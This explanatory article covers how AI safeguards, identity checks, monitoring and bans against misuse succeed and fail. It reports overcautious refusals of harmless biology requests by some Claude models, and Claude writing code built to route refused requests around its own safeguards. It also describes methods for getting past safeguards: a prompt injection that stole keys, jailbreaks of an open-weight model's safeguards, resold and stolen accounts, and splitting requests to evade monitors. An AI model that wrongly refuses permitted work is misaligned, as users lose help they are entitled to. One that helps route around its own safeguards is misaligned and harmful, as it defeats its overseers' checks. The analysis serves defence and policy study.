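Two cases from Anthropic's September 2026 report show what can happen when a safeguard works and the person still wants help. Both involve working scientists who broke Anthropic's rules by using its service from regions where it isn't offered, but Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm.

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, along with every other exchange connected with the application. The applicants planned to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways related to how it spreads and evades immunity. They planned to do the work at a military institute. Such research could help people design vaccines or make the virus more dangerous.

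The request had come through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. Its developers knew that refusals annoyed their customers, so they had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days and extended the system to route biology requests to more permissive models. One of the system's tests failed if a request that Claude would normally reject reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developer had described as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude also helped edit its output.

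Claude's safeguards kept it from writing the application, and the people involved went to another model for the work Claude refused. Anthropic doesn't say whether that model was open-weight or how good its answers were. If it was nearly as good as Claude, the block achieved little beyond exposing the platform, which was still useful, but if it was much worse, the block may have deprived the project of a good deal of help.

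The researcher in the other case was planning experiments on how a highly lethal bird flu virus adapts to mammals, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. All the messages went to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were among Anthropic's weakest models and had looser safeguards. In the tests by Marshall and colleagues, those two refused 28% and 41% of the hazardous requests, while most of Anthropic's stronger models refused over 90%.

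Anthropic estimates that the researcher got limited help, mainly clerical work on data analysis and study design. It concludes that its classifiers forced the researcher to use weaker models. That is plausible, but the company doesn't describe any blocked attempts on stronger models, and the researcher might have chosen a small model because it was cheap. The limited help also depended on the researcher staying with Claude. By May 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier, so they were probably more capable than either model the researcher used.

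In both cases, the safeguards worked, but the activity moved to another model. The bird flu case is easier for Anthropic to fix, because it can put stricter classifiers on its older models or retire them. It can't do either to the competitor's model in the chikungunya case. Marshall and colleagues want developers to adopt a common minimum standard for this reason, though a standard wouldn't affect open-weight models that have already been released.

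### Protection built into the weights

Nobody can supervise a downloaded model, so any lasting protection has to be part of the model itself. Refusals stop some requests. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused to build an attack when the request stated no malicious purpose. CAISI also stresses that it tested only prompting, and that people who run the model themselves can remove its refusals.

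Z.ai evidently took the problem seriously with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor, later used simple techniques to get past those safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on.

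Filtering the training data is a more promising idea, at least for biology. Abliteration can't uncover information that a model never learned. Marshall and colleagues suggest leaving out a very small set of topics, such as detailed guidance on evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. They would let verified scientists use models trained on a larger set of dual-use methods, such as general virus engineering. That compromise isn't available with open weights, because anyone can download the model and use everything it learned, so the developer has to either withhold the dual-use methods from all scientists or give them to everyone.

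Filtering has other limits. As Clifford noted, developers can only filter the training data before they train a model. A user can supply the missing material later by giving the model documents, connecting it to the web or training it further. Filtering also doesn't suit cybersecurity well, since a model has to understand a security flaw to repair it.

*ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological tasks, also lists unlearning, further training meant to make a model forget dangerous material. Unlearning is easier to apply than filtering because it can be done on an existing model. However, Glukhov and colleagues asked smaller questions and still got hazardous information from a version of Llama that had undergone unlearning.

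To find out whether any of these protections resists tampering, a developer has to tamper with the model. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI did this with its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, training it to be as capable as possible at hacking and, with access to a web browser, at creating biological threats. The altered model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "high" threshold for biological risk. This is a good test to run before a release, which can't be reversed. But it supported releasing gpt-oss because the altered model was too weak to be very dangerous, not because its safeguards held, and a developer can't count on the same result with a stronger model.

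### The case for open weights

Many people have good reasons to want a model that no company controls. A hospital or law firm can run one without sending private data to anyone. AISI adds that users can adapt such models to particular tasks and rely on them not to change or disappear. It also says that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights.

Models without safeguards also help people whom closed models wrongly refuse. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a September 2026 test in which a researcher and a molecular biologist asked several models about a method for removing human cells from clinical samples so that other genetic material is easier to study. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The biologist scored the reports from two open-weight models at 85% and the one from the older Claude Opus 5 at 75%, and the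 cheapest of the good answers cost five cents. This was one question with one grader, but broader tests by Marshall and colleagues also found wrongful refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused hazardous requests most often, also refused almost a quarter of the harmless ones, while most models answered over 98% of those.

Defenders also use open-weight models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web also quotes Papadatos of SaferAI, who considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

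The Firefox experiment supports Papadatos on this point. Mozilla had already found and fixed the flaws in its browser, but GLM-5.3 could still exploit them because the fixes hadn't reached users.

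## How are fake, stolen and resold accounts used, and do identity checks help?

Anyone can run an open-weight model without an account, but the strongest closed models usually require one. Some people can't get an account honestly because the provider has banned them or doesn't serve their country, and others could get one but don't want their activity traced to them. Criminals and resellers supply both groups. Identity checks can make fake accounts more expensive, but they only establish who opened an account, and someone else may be using it.

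### What a stolen key is worth

Software usually connects to a company's model with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the paying customer. Anyone who copies the key can send requests at the owner's expense. Developers often leak keys by accident, for example by leaving them in public code or in a phone app's installation file. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys and other secrets.

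According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen API key or use it for computing that someone else pays for, and the key hides the thief because the activity appears under the owner's name. Suppose Ray steals the key that a bakery uses for its ordering chatbot. To the provider, the payment reminders he generates now look like the bakery's. If the provider bans the account, the bakery's chatbot stops working, but Ray has lost only one key.

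In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist wrote a program that searched publicly shared software packages for exposed keys, tested each one, and rotated requests among the working keys to blend in with their owners' traffic. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets. One of these, a campaign-management platform, lost about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions. The hacktivist also used Claude to build a dark web search engine where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted movement.

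An identity check at sign-up couldn't have stopped this campaign, because the hacktivist used accounts that other people had already opened. The owners could have done more to limit the damage. If they had capped spending or restricted their keys to their own servers, the stolen keys would have been much less useful.

Thieves also use one stolen key to get others. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, took AI keys from companies they broke into and switched their attack work to those keys. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

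A Russian-speaking criminal who used to break into hotel-booking platforms began attacking AI companies. One company's automated test environment held its keys for several AI providers. The criminal planted instructions there and got the keys when the system followed them. This was prompt injection, so the criminal didn't need to jailbreak Claude. The criminal then used the stolen keys for further attacks and tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days. The goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, but the criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get it and all of them failed.

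Anthropic stresses that in these cases the thieves took keys from its customers and never got into its own systems. That distinction matters to its security team, but a stolen key gives the same access either way. Control of access therefore depends partly on how careful thousands of customers are.

Microsoft sued over this kind of theft in Virginia in December 2024. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network it calls Storm-2139, which used stolen customer credentials to get into Microsoft's AI services, altered what the services would do, and resold the access. The network also gave buyers detailed instructions for making prohibited content, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, the alleged developers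 lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's complaint also describes a version of their software for Google's cloud, with what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit. If they are right, Storm-2139's customers bought stolen access and a way around the content safeguards together. A jailbreaker has good reason to want both, since losing someone else's account does him little harm.

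### How resellers hide their customers

Many people who buy resold access aren't planning any harm. American AI companies don't offer their services in mainland China, and *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) lists professors, students, software developers and hobbyists among the grey market's customers there. They use "transfer stations", servers outside China that pass requests to the provider and return the answers. In May 2026, the researcher Zilan Qian wrote in ChinaTalk that buyers could usually get access for about 10% of the official price.

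Uren explains that resellers can charge so little because they collect free sign-up credits in bulk, split one subscription among several people, and sell records of their customers' conversations to companies that train models. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* also mentions stolen credentials. Some resellers charge for a top model and supply a cheaper one. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold access to "Claude" but secretly used another model. Its software also stole customers' real Claude logins, which the group sold to other resellers. The advertised discount is therefore a poor guide to the price of genuine access.

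Pooling customers makes the provider's records much harder to interpret. If a dozen people share one account, its history might contain homework, web code, translations and one person's virology, with nothing to show who sent what. A reseller can also spread one customer's requests over many accounts, so that no account contains the whole project. This helps a customer who is using decomposition, and it may happen without the customer asking. Banning an account cuts off all its customers only until the reseller finds another, and the provider may never learn which customer caused the problem.

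One proxy network described by Just Security ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed in unrelated requests to make patterns harder to spot. When Anthropic banned accounts in the campaigns it discovered before February 2026, replacements appeared within hours.

Some services offer zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps no copy of a customer's prompts or the model's answers. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but the provider can't search the conversations later. The platform behind the chikungunya grant application used such a service to hide what its scientists were asking, and the scientists could still reach Claude through zero-retention partners after Anthropic banned the associated accounts. The platform's developers used ordinary resold and fake accounts for their own programming,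 which is presumably how Anthropic learned so much about the platform.

### Distillation on an industrial scale

American AI companies say the largest known users of fake accounts are rival AI companies, which use them for distillation. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually a larger one. Developers often use this standard technique on their own models, but Anthropic calls it illicit when a company does it covertly, without permission and on a large scale.

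This kind of distillation breaks the provider's rules, and it can also enable other misuse. Anthropic says its research found that distilling a frontier model can help another model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. The second model doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. If its weights are openly released, anyone can download a model with those abilities.

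Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's September figures are much larger.

| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
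| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |

An earlier letter from Anthropic, seen by Reuters (2026), attributed 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. The periods overlap, so the two totals can't be added. The September report doesn't give the size of the second pool, so how the account numbers relate is also unclear.

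Alibaba's first pool of accounts used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards to look like ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to the second pool. Some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests the companies used the same proxy services. An operator with thousands of accounts in reserve loses little when a provider bans the ones in use.

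Per-account usage limits would affect these campaigns very differently. At its peak, Alibaba's operation sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through its 5,380 accounts in ten days. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, which is light use even for a person typing by hand.

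Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved exchanges for training. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, wanted to analyse camera footage of a person under surveillance and thought he was using Moonshot's Kimi model. So people can misuse Claude without knowing they are using it, and banning the account that forwarded this customer's request would not affect his account with Moonshot.

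The companies needed more than accounts, because Anthropic also tries to stop users from copying Claude's reasoning. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then used the successful ones on a larger scale. These are jailbreaks in the narrow sense, though they produce training material rather than, say, help with a weapon.

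In one case, a model's safeguards worked after account controls had failed. Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities, but Anthropic says Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results and Zhipu gave up. It switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

### What the accused companies say

Anthropic says it has high confidence in these attributions, but most of the evidence is in its own records, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them.

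The most direct reply came from a Moonshot employee in July, after a White House adviser accused the company of distilling Fable to make its Kimi K3 model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes the employee joking that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in the 15 days after Fable went public. This is a reasonable answer to the claim about Fable, because the interval was short even counting from Anthropic's first release of the model in June. It doesn't answer Anthropic's September accusation, which mainly concerns the older Opus models. Shen also reports that several AI experts criticised the White House for giving no evidence and pointed out that a model's output isn't copyrighted.

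China's government rejects the accusations more broadly. In a statement translated by CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the commerce ministry said that the American claims had no evidence or legal basis and that American companies had distilled Chinese models too. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that on 9 September, the day before Anthropic published its report, the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique. Anthropic agrees that distillation can be legitimate. It objects to secrecy, false identities and stolen payment details, which defending the technique doesn't address.

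Two later developments make Anthropic's account somewhat more credible. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. OpenAI is a competitor too, but its records are separate from Anthropic's. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that China's internet regulator is investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot sent sensitive user data to Claude. The investigation doesn't prove the claim, but the regulator evidently thought it worth checking.

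### Do identity checks help?

When Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, it can require the account holder to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. Qian describes a check that compares a live selfie with a government document, which should be much harder to fake than a phone number or an address.

Resellers get past these checks with forged identity documents. Uren reports that when forgeries fail, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete the verification in person. The selfie and document are then genuine, but the person they show never uses the account.

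The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked AI companies also intercepted identity checks, using a fake website that sat between the victim and a real verification service. The victim completed the genuine check, and the criminal kept the verified session and copies of the documents. Anthropic doesn't say that this gave the criminal any accounts with AI providers, but the method could be used against them too.

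Identity checks can still help by making banned accounts harder to replace, which makes bans much more effective. A check that requires a willing person to show their face probably adds hours of work for a lone attacker.

Resellers can split the cost of verifying an account among their customers. Suppose recruiting someone to do it costs $200. That may well put Ray off if he has to pay it all himself, but if a reseller has 40 customers on the account, it comes to $5 each. Identity checks may therefore push people like Ray towards resellers, where the provider can see less of what they do.

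Resale prices give only a rough idea of whether identity checks work. If genuine accounts had become hard to get, resold access should have become expensive, but Qian found it selling for a tenth of the official price after Anthropic introduced the checks. This isn't strong evidence that the checks fail, because Anthropic checked only some accounts, stolen keys avoid the check altogether, and some of the "Claude" on sale was a different model.

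### Biological research that the classifiers let through

Three of the biological cases in Anthropic's report show why a provider might want to know who is asking. Here too, Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists involved intended harm.

In the third case, Anthropic found that a reseller was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers through one account, which exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used Claude Opus 5 to write a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The proposed work involved live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, at a state-associated laboratory. It aimed to find genes that help a virus evade the immune system and to confirm that removing one of them makes the virus less harmful. Someone could use the same knowledge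 to preserve or strengthen that gene's effect. The classifiers didn't block the requests, which were explicitly about weakening a virus.

The researcher in the fourth case used Claude to build a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for designing improved versions. The stated goal was new painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the catalogue included molecules that act on targets involved in paralysis as well as pain. The fifth researcher redesigned toxins by computer for a national research programme. This researcher also wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague.

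Claude's biological classifier let through nearly all the work in these last two cases, as Anthropic had intended. The company built it to keep novices from getting help with known biological weapons, and the users in these cases were experts working on new compounds. A stricter classifier could have blocked them, but it would also have blocked people developing painkillers.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably tell what a user intends in highly technical dual-use work, and that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. It wants to use information about accounts and institutions to judge whether users are legitimate, and to retain some data to detect misuse. In The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, makes a similar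 point about intent when he says that people don't announce that they want to build a biological weapon.

The orthopoxvirus case does support using information about accounts. The account was created shortly before use with a randomly generated email address, and its operators logged in through proxies also used by a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. None of these signs appear in the text of a grant application, and a virologist using a university account would probably not match them. However, they identify a reseller and cannot show which of its customers might be dangerous.

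The case for information about institutions is weaker. Real institutions or national programmes seem to have backed the scientists, so a check might well have confirmed that they were who they said they were. Someone would still have had to decide whether to trust a national toxin programme. Anthropic avoided that decision in the fourth and fifth cases by banning the accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions, a rule that applies to users there whatever their work.

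Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A rule that excluded everyone at those institutions would stop all of this work, not just the few worrying projects.

### The case for trusted access, and its costs

Providers have developed trusted access furthest in cybersecurity. In its notes on Fable 5, Anthropic says it expects to block high-risk dual-use work, such as testing a system by breaking into it, until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors". The block also affects honest security testers. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber are meant for these testers. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview. For biology, Anthropic says other AI companies have introduced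 restrictions similar to the ones it proposes.

Some evidence suggests that restricting a model to selected users keeps others out. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public can't use, and the criminal who wanted a pre-release model never got one. But a company may not see every attempt, and criminals have had much less time to find ways into restricted models than into ordinary accounts.

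A verified account is also more valuable to a thief, because it unlocks abilities that an ordinary account doesn't. Anthropic says that some groups already try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. A provider can reduce this risk by requiring verified users to protect their accounts well, as Anthropic did in its 2025 rules for exempt users, though a freelance tester would find this harder than a bank would.

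A professional background doesn't guarantee good intentions either. One criminal linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies he had also broken into and extorted. A Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations included a student who had interned at a security company. Both people could have submitted a plausible application for trusted access, supported by real work.

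A provider can vet people more thoroughly, but that limits how many it can admit. Anthropic's poorly vetted contractors show how hard it is to check tens of thousands of people. Vetting a few hundred organisations carefully is much easier, but it excludes people with no organisation to vouch for them, such as independent security researchers, students and scientists at small or little-known laboratories. Some of them do important defensive work. They would have to use weaker or open-weight models, while a criminal with a key stolen from a verified user could still use the most capable ones.

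Verification also reduces honest users' privacy. They have to give an AI company a government document and a picture of their face, which the company could link to everything they ask. To notice when a verified user turns to misuse, the company also has to keep some record of what that person does. A hospital that chose zero data retention to protect its patients may be unable to accept that, even if its staff are trustworthy.

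## What do monitoring and bans catch, and what do they miss?

Identity checks can establish who opened an account, but a provider has to monitor the account to learn how it is used. Monitoring works best against operations that last for weeks, because they leave patterns and give investigators time to connect the accounts involved. It is much weaker against brief misuse. Harmful conversations are also so rare that even an accurate monitor mostly flags innocent ones. When a provider finds an operation, a ban interrupts it but often doesn't end it.

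### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for people who might use ChatGPT to plan violence. Automated systems search users' messages and behaviour for signs of a violation. Trained reviewers then examine whatever the systems flag, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, because software can detect a worrying signal without fully capturing what the person meant. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or ask for a deeper investigation.

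If an offence deserves a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to prevent new ones. It notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. For lesser violations, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists milder measures, such as warnings and limits on access.

The chikungunya grant application shows how a single blocked request can lead to a much larger investigation. Anthropic's classifier stopped the request, but the company looked further because of the virus work and the military institute involved, and found the platform behind the request. It banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks that hid the traffic's origin, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities.

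Investigators often have to link accounts because one account may reveal very little. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a small Russian team that was building software for a swarm of armed drones. The team used eight of the accounts only for ordinary freelance work, so a review of just those eight would have found nothing wrong. In another case, a French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites that looked independent. The sites shared one hosting set-up, which let investigators trace them all to a single Claude account.

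After a ban, Anthropic uses what it learned to improve its classifiers, policies and product safeguards. For example, it built new detections around the habits of the Bangladeshi fake-news operator because it expected him to come back.

### Stopping an exchange and finding it later

A classifier that blocks requests has to decide within moments, often from a single conversation. An investigator can review weeks of activity and outside evidence, but by then the user already has the model's answers.

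A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude. Similarly, banning the consultant who built Mali's phone surveillance platform ended Claude's help with the engineering, but the platform kept working because it runs on local computers with its own model.

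Some harm happens too quickly for a later review to prevent. In one of the ShinyHunters break-ins, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An investigator who read the conversation the next morning would have been too late to help that victim, but could have protected later ones.

Providers usually have more time to act against influence campaigns. Social media companies tend to notice a campaign once its posts are circulating, whereas Anthropic may see someone planning it and writing the material. The French agency's network had published at least 8,913 articles when Anthropic banned it, but most of the articles Anthropic identified had attracted little visible interest from real readers. Anthropic also found a commercial surveillance platform aimed at users in Iran and the Persian Gulf while it was still a pilot,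 and saw no sign that the later stages had reached real targets. Monitoring caught both operations after the model had already helped them, but early enough to limit the harm.

### What ban totals measure

According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no total for banned accounts. Its figures for the first half of 2026 cover other matters, including 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. OpenAI also publishes moderation data for the European Union, but the data aren't a simple count of bans. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company counts every action it takes over a piece of content separately and includes warnings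 under suspensions.

Anthropic's total combines violations of its usage policy, terms of service and rules on supported countries, with no breakdown. A student in an unsupported country who wants help with homework counts the same as someone developing malware. The eightfold rise could reflect more misuse, better detection, more users, a campaign against resellers or some mixture of these.

The total also rises when banned people open new accounts and are banned again. Suppose one provider bans 1,000 people and none return. Another bans 1,000 people, but each opens nine more accounts and loses those too. The second provider can report 10,000 bans, although its bans were less effective. It would be more useful to know how long harmful accounts operated before the provider banned them, and how many of their owners came back. Neither company gives these figures alongside its totals.

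### Why a good monitor mostly flags innocent people

In a hypothetical example, a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor flags 90% of the harmful conversations (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). It therefore catches 90 harmful conversations and wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless ones.

If $\pi$ is the share of conversations that are harmful, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

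$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}.$$

Because $\pi$ is only 0.00001 here, even a tiny $f$ produces far more false flags than true ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If each conversation came from a different person, a provider that banned everyone the monitor flagged would ban about 111 innocent users for each guilty one.

A second check can help a great deal. Suppose it also has 90% recall and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless conversations it reads.

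| Checks | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Both, with independent errors | 81 | About 100 | 45% |
| Both, if the second wrongly confirms 20% of the first one's false flags | 81 | About 2,000 | 4% |

The last row covers the likely case that the two checks make related errors. The first check wrongly flags the harmless conversations that look most harmful, such as a novelist's questions about poison, and these are likely to mislead the second check too. Adding the second check also means missing nine more harmful conversations, for a total of 19. A human reviewer may do better than either check, but would need more than 800 hours to read the first check's 10,000 false flags at five minutes each.

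A provider could also wait until an account has several flags before banning it. Someone with 20 harmful conversations would collect about 18 flags, while an honest person with 1,000 conversations would average only one. Banning after a single flag would ban that honest person 63% of the time. Waiting works less well for a virologist, whose ordinary questions may trigger the same false alarm every day. It also fails against someone who spreads the harmful conversations over 20 accounts.

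False alarms are less of a problem when monitoring doesn't require judging intent. Of the 15,079 child-safety reports Anthropic made in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares uploaded files with known abuse material. This method wouldn't work against Ray, the hypothetical fraudster, because nobody can compile a similar list of the payment reminders he might send.

### Monitoring a series of requests

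Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues (2025) built a sequential monitor to detect decomposition. Pramod and colleagues describe and test it in their benchmark. As each new request arrives, the monitor rereads everything so far and estimates whether the requests add up to a harmful goal. Chen and colleagues split harmful tasks for AI agents into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests, and people checked the results. Mixing in unrelated harmless requests made the goal harder to recognise.

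The test credited the monitor for any flag it raised up to and including the request that made the harmful goal achievable. A flag on the first message therefore counted as much as one raised when the danger was becoming clear.

Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford also measured timing. Their October 2026 benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts, including Chen and colleagues' split tasks, versions with harmless requests mixed in, versions in which the agent refuses, and prompt injections. An open-weight Gemma model wrote the agent's side of the conversations and simulated its tools. For each harmful transcript, the researchers marked a "harm window", which starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal.

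In one transcript, the agent agrees at message 25 to send an email that tricks people into giving up their passwords. It then collects the passwords, logs in and, at message 68, sends the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would be too early because nothing harmful has happened yet, and a flag at message 71 would be too late because the attacker already has the data.

The table shows how five of the 17 monitor configurations did on split tasks, with Gemma as the monitor. Each was allowed to wrongly flag up to 10% of the harmless transcripts.

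| What the monitor did | Harmful transcripts flagged at any point | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| Judged each of the agent's messages alone | 78% | 33% |
| Read the whole conversation and judged the tasks' combined intent | 96% | 17% |
| Read the whole conversation and judged the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Extracted suspicious passages, then scored them | 93% | 50% |
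| Used one of Chen and colleagues' basic prompts | 94% | 14% |

Most of the mistimed flags came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. How much this matters depends on what the provider does with a flag. An early flag may help if it only opens an investigation, because the provider learns of a harmful conversation before the damage is done. But if the flag automatically blocks or bans the user, the provider is acting before there is much evidence, and a reviewer who checks the conversation may find nothing to justify the decision.

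Even when the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations on most of the models tested. A provider may want to know about these users, since a refused request can be a sign of bad intentions, but it shouldn't count these flags as harm prevented.

The 10% false-positive budget is far too large for the example of 10 million conversations. A monitor that used all of it would wrongly flag about a million conversations, a hundred times as many as the first check in the example. If it caught 95 of the 100 harmful ones, about one flag in 10,500 would be correct. Reading every flagged conversation at five minutes each would take one person working full time roughly 40 years.

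The benchmark is too small to show how well the monitors would do at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The false-alarm test on split tasks used about 525 harmless transcripts, so a single mistake gives a rate of almost 0.2%. To test the stricter rate, a provider would need many thousands of harmless conversations, preferably from its own traffic. The use of synthetic transcripts adds other uncertainties. AI models chose where each harm window began in the split tasks, and when two of them labelled the same 40 transcripts, they picked exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time. The main results also don't cover attackers who know about the monitor and try to evade it.

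Like Brown and colleagues' detector, these monitors also can't connect requests that someone sends through unlinked accounts.

### Do bans last?

The chikungunya platform's operator returned within days of the ban and developed the platform through consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. Anthropic could learn more about what he was doing from the renewed activity, but it had to find and ban his accounts again.

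Others prepare for bans, as Alibaba did with its second pool of accounts. The Bangladeshi fake-news operator rotated through 29 accounts. People also resurface on other companies' platforms. The OpenAI tip that exposed the Kenyan tweet writer was about repeat offending on OpenAI's own platform. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an influence operation Anthropic disrupted in 2025 was linked to someone OpenAI had disrupted in 2024.

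These cases don't show how often people come back after a ban, because later reports won't include those who give up or those who return unnoticed. The published cases also over-represent determined, well-funded operators. A ban may well be enough to stop a casual misuser who has only one phone number and one bank card.

How much an operator loses to a ban also depends on where he keeps his work. In a campaign that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the operator ran an AI persona on his own platform and used the same file of standing instructions across hundreds of sessions. Such a person can load the file into a new account and continue, so a ban costs him little more than the price of that account, which can be very low, as calculated earlier.

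### Wrongful bans

An ordinary user may lose far more from a ban than a professional operator does. On 7 and 8 November 2026, many people reported that OpenAI had closed their accounts. According to 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), a Chinese news report, they included subscribers paying $200 a month, and some said they had no warning and could no longer open their saved chats and work. OpenAI's support staff told people how to appeal but didn't explain the closures, and the company didn't publish how many accounts it had closed.

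机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, found that many of the affected accounts had been shared, used to resell access or registered in countries with lower prices, though some people said they had only used their accounts themselves. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes the reports as unverified, so it isn't clear how many bans were mistakes. The reports suggest that a large wave of bans may have more to do with reselling than with dangerous requests.

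In an earlier case that 机器之心 describes, OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" because of work on reverse engineering (taking software apart to understand how it works). OpenAI restored the account after 11 days, apologised, and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering.

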